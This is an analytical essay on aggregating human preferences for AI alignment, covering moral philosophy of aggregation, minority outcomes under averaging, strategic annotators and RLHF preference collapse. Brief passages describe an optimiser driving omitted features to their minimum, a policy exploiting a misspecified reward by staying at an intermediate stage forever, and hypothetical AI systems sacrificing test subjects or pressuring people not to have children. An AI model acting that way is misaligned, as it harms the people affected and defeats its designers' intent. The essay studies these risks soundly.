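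Very weak preferences are also hard to detect. With a choice sharpness of 1, each of the million users picks A with a probability of 50.025%. If each answers once, A's expected lead is 500 answers, but chance typically shifts the lead by about 1,000. A would come out ahead only about 69% of the time, even without the 100 users who prefer B. A screen layout that raised the share of people choosing B by a tenth of a percentage point would have four times the effect of the preference itself. A developer may therefore have to ignore a preference because no affordable survey can measure it, even though it may be large when added up across all users.

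### Small weights and large losses

A preference with a small weight can also matter a great deal to a single person. Suppose a system divides one unit of resources between two goods, so that $x + y = 1$, and that someone gives the second good a weight of 0.01. Compare two ways in which their utility might depend on the amounts:

$$U_1 = \sqrt{x} + 0.01\sqrt{y}, \qquad U_2 = \ln x + 0.01\ln y$$

Under $U_1$, the best division gives the second good about 0.0001 of the resources, for a utility of about 1.00005. A system that ignores the second good sets $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, for a utility of 1. The difference is about 0.00005, so dropping the preference is harmless.

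Under $U_2$, the best division gives the second good about 0.0099 and yields a utility of about −0.056. As $y$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a system that ignores the second good can make the person's utility arbitrarily low. Drinking water is a rough example. It may take 1% of a household's budget, but a household with none can't make up for it with more of everything else.

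In practice, the loss depends on how far the system can reduce the second good. If it leaves one thousandth of the resources for that good, the loss is 0.014. If it leaves one millionth, the loss is 0.082, and each further reduction by a factor of 1,000 adds about 0.07.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model people who care about several features of the world, where improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another. A designer gives an AI system an objective that mentions only some of these features. They prove that if the system's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because the system can always do a little better on its objective by taking resources away from that feature.

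Whether this is a disaster depends on how low that level is and how much people mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions that together guarantee an arbitrarily large loss. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The logarithmic example meets both if each good is measured by its logarithm, which can fall without limit. The square-root example doesn't meet the second, because the amount of a good can't fall below zero and having none of it makes the person only slightly worse off.

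They illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, overall utility rises at first and then falls below where it started.

A preference that a developer has filtered out is an omitted feature in this sense. The theorem assumes that the system pursues its objective to the limit. Current training of language models avoids this by penalising large departures from the starting model. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way a small error can have a large effect. In its example, the objective gives a small reward for reaching a stage that is useful only as a step towards the real goal, and the best policy under that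 objective is to stay there forever.

As remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted features at their current levels and updating the objective as conditions change. Updating the objective matters because the strength of a preference depends on what people already have. In the logarithmic example, a little more of either good is worth about the same near the best division. When the second good has fallen to one thousandth of the resources, a little more of it is worth ten times as much as a little more of the first.

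Annotators can seem indifferent to a quality only because every answer they see has enough of it. If all the answers in a comparison are polite, politeness will hardly affect anyone's choice. People will still mind if a developer concludes from those choices that nobody cares about politeness, and then trains a model that stops being polite.

### When dropping a preference is safe

Dropping an answer is safe when there is good evidence that it was a slip, such as a failed attention check or the same person choosing differently when shown the question again. The three ratings of a greeting come close to meeting that standard, but the answers of the twelve annotators who chose the other advice on back pain don't, because nobody has asked them again.

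Dropping a real but weak preference takes more care. If $n$ people hold preferences of strength at most $\delta$, and the winning option leads by $M$ units of utility once the developer has dropped them, the filter can't have changed the winner as long as

$$n\,\delta < M$$

If each person's preference is 0.001 and the lead is 500, the condition fails for a million people, whose preferences total 1,000, but holds for 100,000 people, whose preferences total 100. A developer who knows the choice sharpness can estimate $\delta$ by repeating some questions. For example, at a sharpness of 1, someone who picks the same option 55% of the time has a preference of about 0.2. The test also assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that their sum is the right standard.

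Developers also need to know who loses influence. The deleted answers weren't random errors if the filter removes far more from one group than from others, or if the average verdict moves in one direction after filtering, as it did with the harm ratings. To check this, developers have to keep the original labels and a record of who gave them. Jha couldn't compare groups of annotators in two of the four datasets he examined, because HelpSteer2 had published combined scores without the annotators' identities and PRISM had only one person rate each conversation.

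Finally, the trained system mustn't be able to make something people weakly prefer so scarce that they would care strongly about it. Testing the system with the same people after training can show whether this has happened. If a developer can't rule it out, giving the preference a smaller weight is safer than deleting it. In the logarithmic example, cutting the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the person's utility by 0.014 units, while cutting the weight to zero can lower utility by any amount.

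## Whether many small preferences can outweigh a few large ones

When a million users prefer behaviour A by 0.001 units each and 100 users prefer B by 5 units each, the utilitarian sum favours A by 1,000 to 500. This assumes that it is right to add small preferences together at all, which moral philosophers have disputed since the 1970s. They mostly use cases in which everyone knows what each person stands to lose, so measurement isn't the problem.

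T. M. Scanlon described the best-known case in 1998. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, someone would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. If he waits an hour for the match to end, his injury won't get worse, but the shocks will continue.

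Full aggregation adds up everyone's losses, so with enough viewers Jones has to wait. Non-aggregation compares his loss with each viewer's separately, and since no viewer loses nearly as much as he does, he doesn't have to wait. Limited aggregation also adds losses up, but leaves out any that are too small compared with the largest competing loss.

### Preferences and claims

All three positions concern harms or claims, which differ from preferences. A person has a claim when others owe it to them to consider their interests, and the claim is stronger when more is at stake for them. In 1975, Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but he has a stronger claim to other people's help with getting food than with building the monument.

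The difference matters in the transmitter room case, where a fanatical viewer might sincerely prefer fifteen minutes of football to almost anything else. A utility function fitted to his choices would assign an enormous loss to missing it, but Jones still has the stronger claim. Similarly, the 100 users who prefer B by 5 units have strong claims if B protects their health, but not if they just detest the typeface in A.

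A system that learns only preferences therefore lacks some of the information these positions require. Someone must also judge which interests are serious, and the man with the monument would probably reject that judgement. A full aggregator can avoid this problem by adding up preferences as they are, but then the fanatical viewer's wish counts at full strength.

### Adding everything up

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough mild headaches can be worse than a death. He addresses consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are. His argument has three premises:

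1. Some number of people suffering a terrible injury, such as severe mutilation, is worse than one death.
2. Some larger number of people suffering a slightly smaller harm is worse still, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
3. "Worse than" is transitive, meaning that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z.

If five steps of increasing harm led from a headache to a death, and a hundred cases of each harm outweighed one case of the next, ten billion headaches would be worse than one death. A consequentialist would then consider it permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent those headaches.

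One reply is that somewhere in the chain, one harm is worse than any number of cases of the next. Norcross finds this hard to believe even of death, because it would mean that one death was worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. The chain must also reach headaches in a finite number of steps. Making each harm milder than the last does not guarantee this, since severities of 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on keep falling but never go below 1. Norcross's chain avoids this problem if a short list of familiar injuries is enough to get from death to headaches.

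Another way is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin compared a series of very long lives, starting with one that includes two years of torture. In each later life, the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, and the life seems worse than the one before. In the last life, the only pain is a sore hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years, yet most people would choose that life over the first. Norcross replies that nobody can imagine such a life well enough to trust this reaction. Two years out of 32 million is proportionally less than three minutes of an eighty-year life.

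Norcross also argues that most people already accept such trade-offs. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though the benefit of faster driving is mainly convenience. He considers several differences between this case and killing someone to prevent headaches, including that nobody knows who the victims will be and that drivers accept the risk. He answers that the victims include children, pedestrians and people harmed by pollution, who may not have accepted the risk.

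His argument is hard for a consequentialist to reject, but others can deny that total harm always determines whom we have a duty to help. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, suggests that one person's claim can be more urgent even when ignoring it would produce the better outcome. On this view, the station would owe Jones a rescue even if interrupting the broadcast for a billion viewers were a worse outcome than his hour of pain.

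### Comparing people one by one

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding even when the harms are equal. In his main case, someone has a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek reasons as follows:

1. If the drug belonged to David, he could permissibly use it to save himself.
2. If David may do this, so may anyone else who owns the drug and has no special obligation to the five.
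3. So nobody is required to save the five just because there are more of them.

If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", since none of the five would lose more than one life. Taurek likewise says that many people's headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. If all six people were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

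Parfit disputes the second premise. People may give some priority to their own lives, but a bystander who would lose nothing doesn't share that permission. Taurek doesn't make this distinction, so he has to accept, and does accept, that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Parfit also thinks that sums of suffering make sense. Fifty headaches can be worse for one person than a migraine, and they involve no less suffering if fifty people have one each. He writes "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more" in reply to the charge that counting people treats them unequally.

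*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view also leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a rescuer can save Ann, or Bob, or both Bob and Cara. Saving Bob and Cara is better than saving Bob alone, since it helps Cara and harms nobody. But Taurek would allow the rescuer to switch from saving Bob and Cara to saving Ann, and then from saving Ann to saving Bob alone. These two permissible switches would leave Cara to die without benefiting anyone.

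Scanlon's version avoids some of these problems. He holds that an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a billion viewers can't combine their complaints. Jones's objection to waiting is stronger than any single viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so the station must rescue him. This fits the idea that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects.

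When the harms are equal, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie. If one person is in danger on each side and a second person joins one of them, the newcomer could object to a principle under which their presence made no difference. He can therefore require a rescuer to save five people instead of one. But this doesn't help when the harms are slightly unequal. If one person faces death and a thousand face being bedridden for life, a strict comparison of individuals favours saving the one, however many others there are. Scanlon considered allowing somewhat smaller harms to count in such cases.

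### Counting only claims that are close enough

Frances Kamm outlined this compromise, and Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed it into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim is stronger the more a person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. If $s_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim and $s^*$ is the strength of the strongest claim competing with it, the claim counts only if it is large enough relative to $s^*$. As a simple formula,

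$$s_i \ge \lambda\, s^*$$

where $\lambda$ is a fraction that someone has to choose. The rescuer then adds up the claims that count and satisfies the largest total. The table assumes that the audience is large enough for full aggregation to favour it.

| Choice | Full aggregation | Scanlon's one-by-one comparison | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent one death or five | Five | Five, by the tie-break | Five |
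| Prevent one death or 1,000 people being bedridden for life | The 1,000 | The one death | The 1,000 |
| Rescue Jones or let the audience watch | Let them watch | Rescue Jones | Rescue Jones |

Many people share all three judgements in the last column. Unlike the cut-offs that developers apply because weak preferences are hard to measure, the principle leaves small claims out only when a much stronger claim competes with them.

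Voorhoeve explains the cut-off by looking at the choice from each person's point of view. People are allowed to save their own legs rather than a stranger's life, so a claim to keep one's legs counts against a claim to live. They aren't allowed to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a claim to live. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) says a claim counts if an observer could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

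The chain of harms causes trouble for this view too. Let $\lambda$ be one tenth, and suppose a rescuer can help only one of three groups:

| Group | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One person facing death | 100 | 100 |
| Ten people who will each lose a leg | 20 | 200 |
| 100 people who will each sprain a wrist | 3 | 300 |

If the rescuer can help only one of two groups, saving ten people's legs takes priority over preventing one death, and preventing the sprained wrists takes priority over saving the legs. But preventing the death takes priority over preventing the sprained wrists, because a sprained wrist (3) is less than a tenth as serious as a death (100). If all three options are available, the wrists don't count against the death, so the rescuer should save the legs. If the dying person then recovers unaided, the rescuer should prevent the sprained wrists instead. Voorhoeve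 accepts that the choice between two options can depend on a third, and he thinks this is reasonable because the third option changes which claims are relevant. That defence has some force, but it would be hard to explain to the ten people why they should each lose a leg because someone else recovered.

Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* raises a related problem about which claim sets the standard. If each claim is judged against the strongest claim in the other group, adding identical people to both groups can reverse the decision. Suppose one group contains the dying person and the other contains the ten people who will lose a leg. The second group wins by 200 to 100. Now add fifty people with sprained wrists to each group. Those in the first group count because the strongest claim against them is a lost leg, and they bring its total to 250. Those in the second group don't count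 because the strongest claim against them is a death, so its total stays at 200 and the first group wins.

Comparing every claim with the strongest one in either group fixes this example but creates another problem. In a choice between the 100 wrists and the ten legs, the wrist claims outweigh the leg claims by 300 to 200. If a dying person joins the group with the wrists, the wrist claims become too weak to count beside a life, so the group's total falls to 100 and it loses because it now includes someone whose life is in danger.

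Liao and Lim (2024) reply with a fixed threshold in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. Any claim above the threshold takes priority over all claims below it, and claims on the same side add up normally. This removes the reversals, because a claim's status no longer depends on what it competes with. But one harm just above the threshold outweighs any number just below it, and this is the break in the chain that Norcross finds implausible. A defender of limited aggregation has to accept either such a break or decisions that change with the available options.

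### Small risks of large harms

Risk makes these problems harder to avoid, because a small chance of death can count as a small claim. Suppose a health service can either remove a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of ten million people or save one known patient's leg. If death is a harm of 100, losing a leg is a harm of 20, and a claim's strength is the harm multiplied by its probability, each of the ten million has a claim of 0.0001 and the patient has a claim of 20. Limited aggregation favours saving the leg, although about ten people will probably die as a result.

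The health service could instead count the deaths it expects, even though nobody knows who will die. Each death then has a strength of 100, and preventing ten deaths easily takes priority. But this approach can override what everyone wants. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, starts from two comparisons. The first is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The second is that it is better for them all to run this risk than to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. If both are true, five million such headaches are worse than one death.

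A limited aggregator who multiplies each person's harm by its probability rejects the first comparison, because each person's risk is too small to count against a certain death. A limited aggregator who counts expected deaths instead rejects the second, because headaches don't count against about five deaths, and so must give all five million people a headache even if they would all prefer the risk.

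This also weakens the comparison between speed limits and the transmitter room. People on the road mostly accept a small risk for their own benefit, while Jones would suffer for the benefit of others. Someone can accept many such risks without agreeing to leave Jones where he is. The argument remains strong for pedestrians and children who bear the risk but get little of the benefit.

### Lotteries and proportional fairness

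When a good can't be divided, Broome's proportional view of fairness supports a weighted lottery, which gives each person a chance at the good instead of a share of it. Broome separates claims, which are owed to particular people, from other reasons for giving someone a good, such as the benefit to society. He allows that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so a lottery isn't always right.

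*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that this reasoning is especially compelling for AI systems because they operate at great scale, share data and often resemble one another. Suppose ten employers use the same model, which always ranks one applicant just below another. Without randomness, the lower-ranked applicant loses all ten jobs. If each employer instead held an independent lottery that gave her a 49% chance, she would have about a 99.9% chance of at least one offer.

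Lotteries are less helpful when one large claim competes with many small ones. If Jones has a claim of 100 and each of a billion viewers has a claim of 0.001, the viewers' claims total a million. A lottery weighted by total claims would give Jones about one chance in 10,000. If the viewers' side were instead weighted only by its largest single claim, Jones would almost certainly win. So before setting the odds, the designer has to decide whether small claims add up.

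Parfit grants that tossing a coin between David and the five would give David something of value, but he thinks the extra lives outweigh it. He adds that relying more on luck doesn't abolish bad luck. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers and equal chances can both matter. That view would allow a lottery when the groups are nearly equal in size and saving the larger group when they aren't.

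### The safety of non-aggregative rules

A person who agrees with Taurek will rarely have to choose between a few lives and millions, but a powerful AI system might. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving such a system a respectable moral theory would not necessarily make it safe. People usually abandon a theory when it recommends something catastrophic, but developers can't count on an AI system to do the same.

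D'Alessandro considers several ways for a non-aggregative system to choose between saving a few people and saving many. It could choose either group arbitrarily, toss a fair coin, or weight the coin by the size of each group. It could also save the larger group because it values each life equally and wants to achieve as many of its goals as possible. He regards the arbitrary choice and the fair coin as plainly unsafe, since both treat the loss of millions as no worse than the loss of one. Saving the larger group for this reason works when the harms are the same, but it doesn't determine how lives trade off against other goals, since a system could value every human life equally and still value something else more.

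D'Alessandro applies the weighted coin to an imagined choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, where it gives odds of only two to one against extinction. This example doesn't quite fit Taurek's argument, which concerns choices between entirely separate groups. If the half who die would also die in the extinction, nobody gains from extinction. But the same difficulty arises if a system can save either one third of humanity or the other two thirds, because a weighted coin would sacrifice the larger group one time in three.

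Scanlon's tie-break would avoid that result, and so would limited aggregation, since both favour the larger group when the harms are equal. D'Alessandro agrees that limited aggregation isn't indifferent between one death and extinction, but points out that it is an incomplete theory and that any rules combined with it bring their own risks. For example, a rule that counts harming people much more heavily than benefiting them might lead an AI system to conclude that creating people is wrong, because every life contains some suffering. The system might then try to persuade people to stop having children, or do something worse.

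Full aggregation also has dangers. D'Alessandro notes that a system that maximises expected utility could sacrifice many human test subjects if the expected benefits were large enough. Developers could add an absolute ban on risking serious harm, but almost every action carries some such risk, so the ban would leave the system unable to act. If they banned only actions above a certain level of risk, they would need a rule for emergencies in which every option exceeded that level. Without such a rule, the system would have no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction.

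## What averaging does to minority groups

A group that makes up 30% of the people can find that an averaged system sides with it in far fewer than 30% of disputes. This can happen even when everyone reports honestly and the designer counts each person equally.

### Averaging what people value

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 inferring how much weight each participant gives to the features of an outcome, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. The car would then average these weights across participants and choose the outcome that scores higher under the averaged weights.

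In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this proposal for a population of two groups, each of which agrees internally. They treat each group's weights as a vector, an arrow of fixed length whose direction shows which features matter and in what proportion. The angle $\theta$ between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree, from 0° if they agree about everything to 180° if they agree about nothing. If the differences between outcomes point in all directions equally often, the groups disagree about a share $\theta/180°$ of all choices.

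Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of the population. The average of the weights then points at an angle $\phi$ from the majority's arrow, where

$$\tan\phi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

The system goes against the majority in a share $\phi/180°$ of all choices, so the minority prevails in a share $\phi/\theta$ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All choices where the system agrees with the minority |
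|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 63% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |

The minority's share falls because part of its influence has no effect on decisions. At 90°, its whole arrow pulls the average sideways. At 150°, most of its arrow points against the majority's. That part shortens the average without turning it, and only the average's direction affects decisions. A minority that disagrees more therefore has more disputes with the majority but wins a smaller share of them. Beyond about 115°, a 30% minority would do better if the car decided by tossing a coin, which would agree with it half the time.

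These figures depend on disputes being spread evenly over all directions. If the choices a system faces are mostly of one kind, the minority could win nearly all of its disputes or none. Members of real groups also disagree with one another, which Feffer and colleagues left out to keep the analysis simple.

### When groups report strategically

A group that knows how the system combines reports may do better by misstating its weights. If the majority is honest, a minority with share $\alpha$ can turn the average by up to the angle whose sine is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 25.4° for a 30% minority. When the groups' true weights are 150° apart, this raises the minority's share of disputes won from 12.5% to 16.9%. Its best misreport is 115° from the majority's weights, which makes it look less opposed to the majority than it is. This turns the average further than an honest report because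 more of it is perpendicular to the majority's weights.

But Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average point exactly where the majority wants. Suppose the minority reports weights at right angles to the majority's true weights. The majority can then report weights rotated 25.4° from its true ones in the opposite direction. The minority's sideways pull is 0.3 × 1 and the majority's is 0.7 × 0.43, so the two cancel. The minority has too few members to do the same.

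In a pure equilibrium, each group makes one definite report, and neither could do better by changing only its own. The majority would change its report if the average pointed anywhere other than the majority's true direction, so the majority wins every dispute in every pure equilibrium. With a 30% minority, a pure equilibrium exists whenever the groups are less than about 155° apart, so the minority's 26% and 12.5% both fall to zero. With a 45% minority, the limit is about 125°. Beyond the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome never settles.

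Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members needn't coordinate, as long as they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. Annotators paid to compare chatbot answers rarely know either, and one person among thousands barely moves the average. The result applies better to open consultations, where organised groups can see the running totals. Even there, it depends on the majority responding. If only the minority organises, the minority gains, as Tay's most persistent users did.

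### Why exaggeration pays

Because every arrow in that analysis has the same length, people can misstate what they care about but not how much they care overall. If a rule also counts intensity, they can gain by misstating that too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case with two annotators. With the features named here for clarity, one annotator cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth.

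| | Accuracy | Warmth | Honest total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, A wins and each gets 0.5. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, B wins, and she gets 0.75 while the other gets nothing. A similar lie works under a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, because she can make herself appear to be the worst off.

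One dishonest annotator can do far more damage in a larger group. Suppose ten annotators value accuracy at 1 per unit and an eleventh values only rhyme, also at 1 per unit. Answer A has 0.99 units of accuracy. Answer B has 0.01 units of rhyme and one unit of emoji, which nobody values. If the eleventh annotator claims to value emoji at 10 per unit, B wins 10 to 9.9, although B's true value to the group is 0.01 and A's is 9.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a single strategic annotator can make one recent method perform almost arbitrarily badly.

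The example works only if one person may claim as much intensity as the other ten combined. Capping each person's claims would limit the damage, but it would also reduce the weight of anyone who really does care ten times as much.

Annotators can also gain by exaggerating when they report probabilities. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one annotator favours the first answer by 60% to 40%, and all the others favour the second by 80% to 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so the first answer gets one third. If the lone annotator instead reports about 87% for the first answer and 13% for the second, the first answer gets the 60% he wanted, no matter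 how many others disagree with him.

### What it costs to prevent misreporting

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the achievable total utility. Their proof uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem applies to rules without randomness that can select any of at least three options, when people may rank those options in any order. Such a rule is strategyproof only if one fixed person always gets their favourite.

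Letting one person's preferences decide can lose most of the value available to the group. If 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, the second choice gives a total of 99, but any one person's favourite gives only about 1. Choosing the person by lottery doesn't help, because the result is still somebody's favourite.

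Rules can do better if the developer makes further assumptions about people or options. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each annotator's weights separately and take the median for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. A median resists exaggeration because an annotator whose weight is already above it can't raise it by claiming a higher weight. The researchers prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator answers more questions, provided the system can adjust every feature independently of the others. That condition fails if, for example, a more detailed answer has to be longer.

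They also argue that the method approaches the best average utility as the number of annotators grows. This requires the median and the average to converge. They do when opinions are symmetric, but may not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Among the 100 people choosing between behaviours A and B, the median person prefers A by 0.1, while the average preference favours B by 0.11. Adding more people in the same proportions would not close that gap. In the two-group case, Feffer and colleagues note that the median for each feature is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

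In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) remove the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which answer to each question a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. They prove that a broad family of such voting rules is strategyproof when utilities are weighted sums of known features.

Random dictatorship, one member of the family, picks a person at random and follows their preferences. A 30% minority then gets its way in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. But among the 100 people, it gives an expected total of only 10.1 units, while choosing B would give 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit, because the minority's preference could be even stronger. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations,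 self-driving cars and chatbot answers, where there was no large, nearly indifferent majority opposing a few people with very strong preferences.

Park and colleagues also propose keeping annotators honest by charging each one for the loss that counting their report imposes on everyone else. In the example with accuracy and warmth, the first annotator's lie lowers the other's payoff by 0.5, so after the charge she would have 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she gets by being honest. But honest people pay too. Without the second annotator, the first would get B and 0.75, so the second owes 0.25 merely for wanting something different. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax or a company could adjust annotators' pay. Either would make influence easier to afford for richer people and would charge the most to those whose views differ from everyone else's.

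### How a good average hides a badly served group

Suppose training raises the utility of ninety people from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers that of ten others from 0.5 to 0.2. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so a developer who looks only at the average sees an improvement. Groupwise distortion compares what each group gets with the most any single policy could give that group. If the best policy for the ten would give them 0.8, their distortion is 0.8/0.2, or 4, regardless of the figure for the whole population.

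Brodkey and colleagues measured this in their coffee experiment for the whole population and for groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, whether they had children and whether they worked from home. They ran a parallel experiment with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, supplied the ratings while playing sixteen personas with different ages, education and tastes. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

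| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| The same method, with policies that depend on group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee experiment, both methods that trained one policy for everyone raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group did better when the system chose coffees at random. In the sky experiment, training greatly helped the worst-served group, partly because two of the six answers were false and few personas liked them best. Training one policy on everyone's preferences therefore helps minorities most when people mostly agree on which options are better, and can hurt them when the choice is only a matter of personal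 preference.

Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups after looking at a separate part of the data, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. The results show that a good average can hide a poor result for a group, but not how large the gap usually is.

### Unequal satisfaction and unequal harm

Unequal satisfaction means that a system fits some people's preferences better than others', as when some coffee drinkers get the wrong coffee. It differs from unequal harm, which leaves some people worse off in their health, income, safety or rights. For example, a poorer student who never learns about a grant may be unable to afford college, even if she was only mildly interested in reading about it. A group can suffer either without the other, so evidence of one isn't enough to establish the other.

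The vector analysis measures neither, because it counts all disputes equally, regardless of what is at stake. A minority that wins 26% of its disputes might win all the serious ones or only the trivial ones. Both experiments by Brodkey and colleagues use ratings, so they measure satisfaction.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use "harm" to mean that a method serves someone worse than a model that picks between answers at random. They took 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot answers from the Community Alignment dataset and described each answer by 15 features. They then estimated how much weight each person gives each feature, and calculated how well several methods would serve them. Some people were harmed in this sense under standard RLHF, and some were also harmed under maximising total utility and under random dictatorship. These people are the counterpart of the minority that would prefer the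 car to toss a coin.

That is good evidence that some people's tastes can systematically lose out, although it depends on how well 15 features capture what people like. It isn't evidence that a chatbot damaged anyone's health or finances. The kidney data have the same limit despite the serious subject, because a participant's utility reflects how closely the decisions match their opinion about who should get a kidney, not whether they get one themselves.

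### How training narrows answers towards the majority

Pooling annotators' comparisons in standard RLHF doesn't necessarily shut a minority out. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model that answered with the reward model's own probabilities would have the same average effect on each person as a system that picks a random annotator for every question and copies their choice. The proof assumes that training and use involve the same mix of questions. With such a model, a 30% minority would get its way about 30% of the time.

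The next stage of training can remove that share. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer and 30% the other, the Bradley–Terry model puts the scores about 0.85 points apart. Starting from a model that is equally likely to give either answer, perfect training produces these results:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Majority's answer | Minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
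| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Xiao and colleagues described the problem in 2024 and called its extreme case "preference collapse". A user who asks once sees little difference between a system that gives the majority's answer 70% of the time and one that always gives it. Across millions of conversations, though, the second system never gives the minority's answer. The small language model that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained to name colours collapsed in this way.

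Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure how pooling preferences affects different groups. They programmed 60 artificial raters, 20 to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on all the comparisons, then sorted them into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each. They tested both approaches on raters they had left out of training.

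| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Minority" 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling preferences lets the majority dominate. They measured how often a reward model agreed with raters, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 15.9 percentage points with one model and 9.6 with separate models. But all three groups were the same size, so the experiment had no majority. The single model also agreed with raters less often than a coin toss would, so it had mostly failed to learn what they wanted.

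The test raters probably supplied only about 80 comparisons per group, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 15 points. The 6.3-point reduction in the gap could easily be due to chance. The preferences concerned only style, the reward model was a simple logistic regression, and the researchers didn't train a language model on its scores. The experiment suggests that separate models can fit conflicting style preferences better, but it provides little evidence about minorities and none about harm.

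*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. It compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly, and asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch. Americans were deeply divided over whether they approved of President Biden, but one OpenAI model trained on human feedback put more than 99% of its probability on approving of him.

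Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The default answers of the model they tested were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared models before and after alignment training and found signs that the training made the models' answers match the distribution of human opinion less closely.

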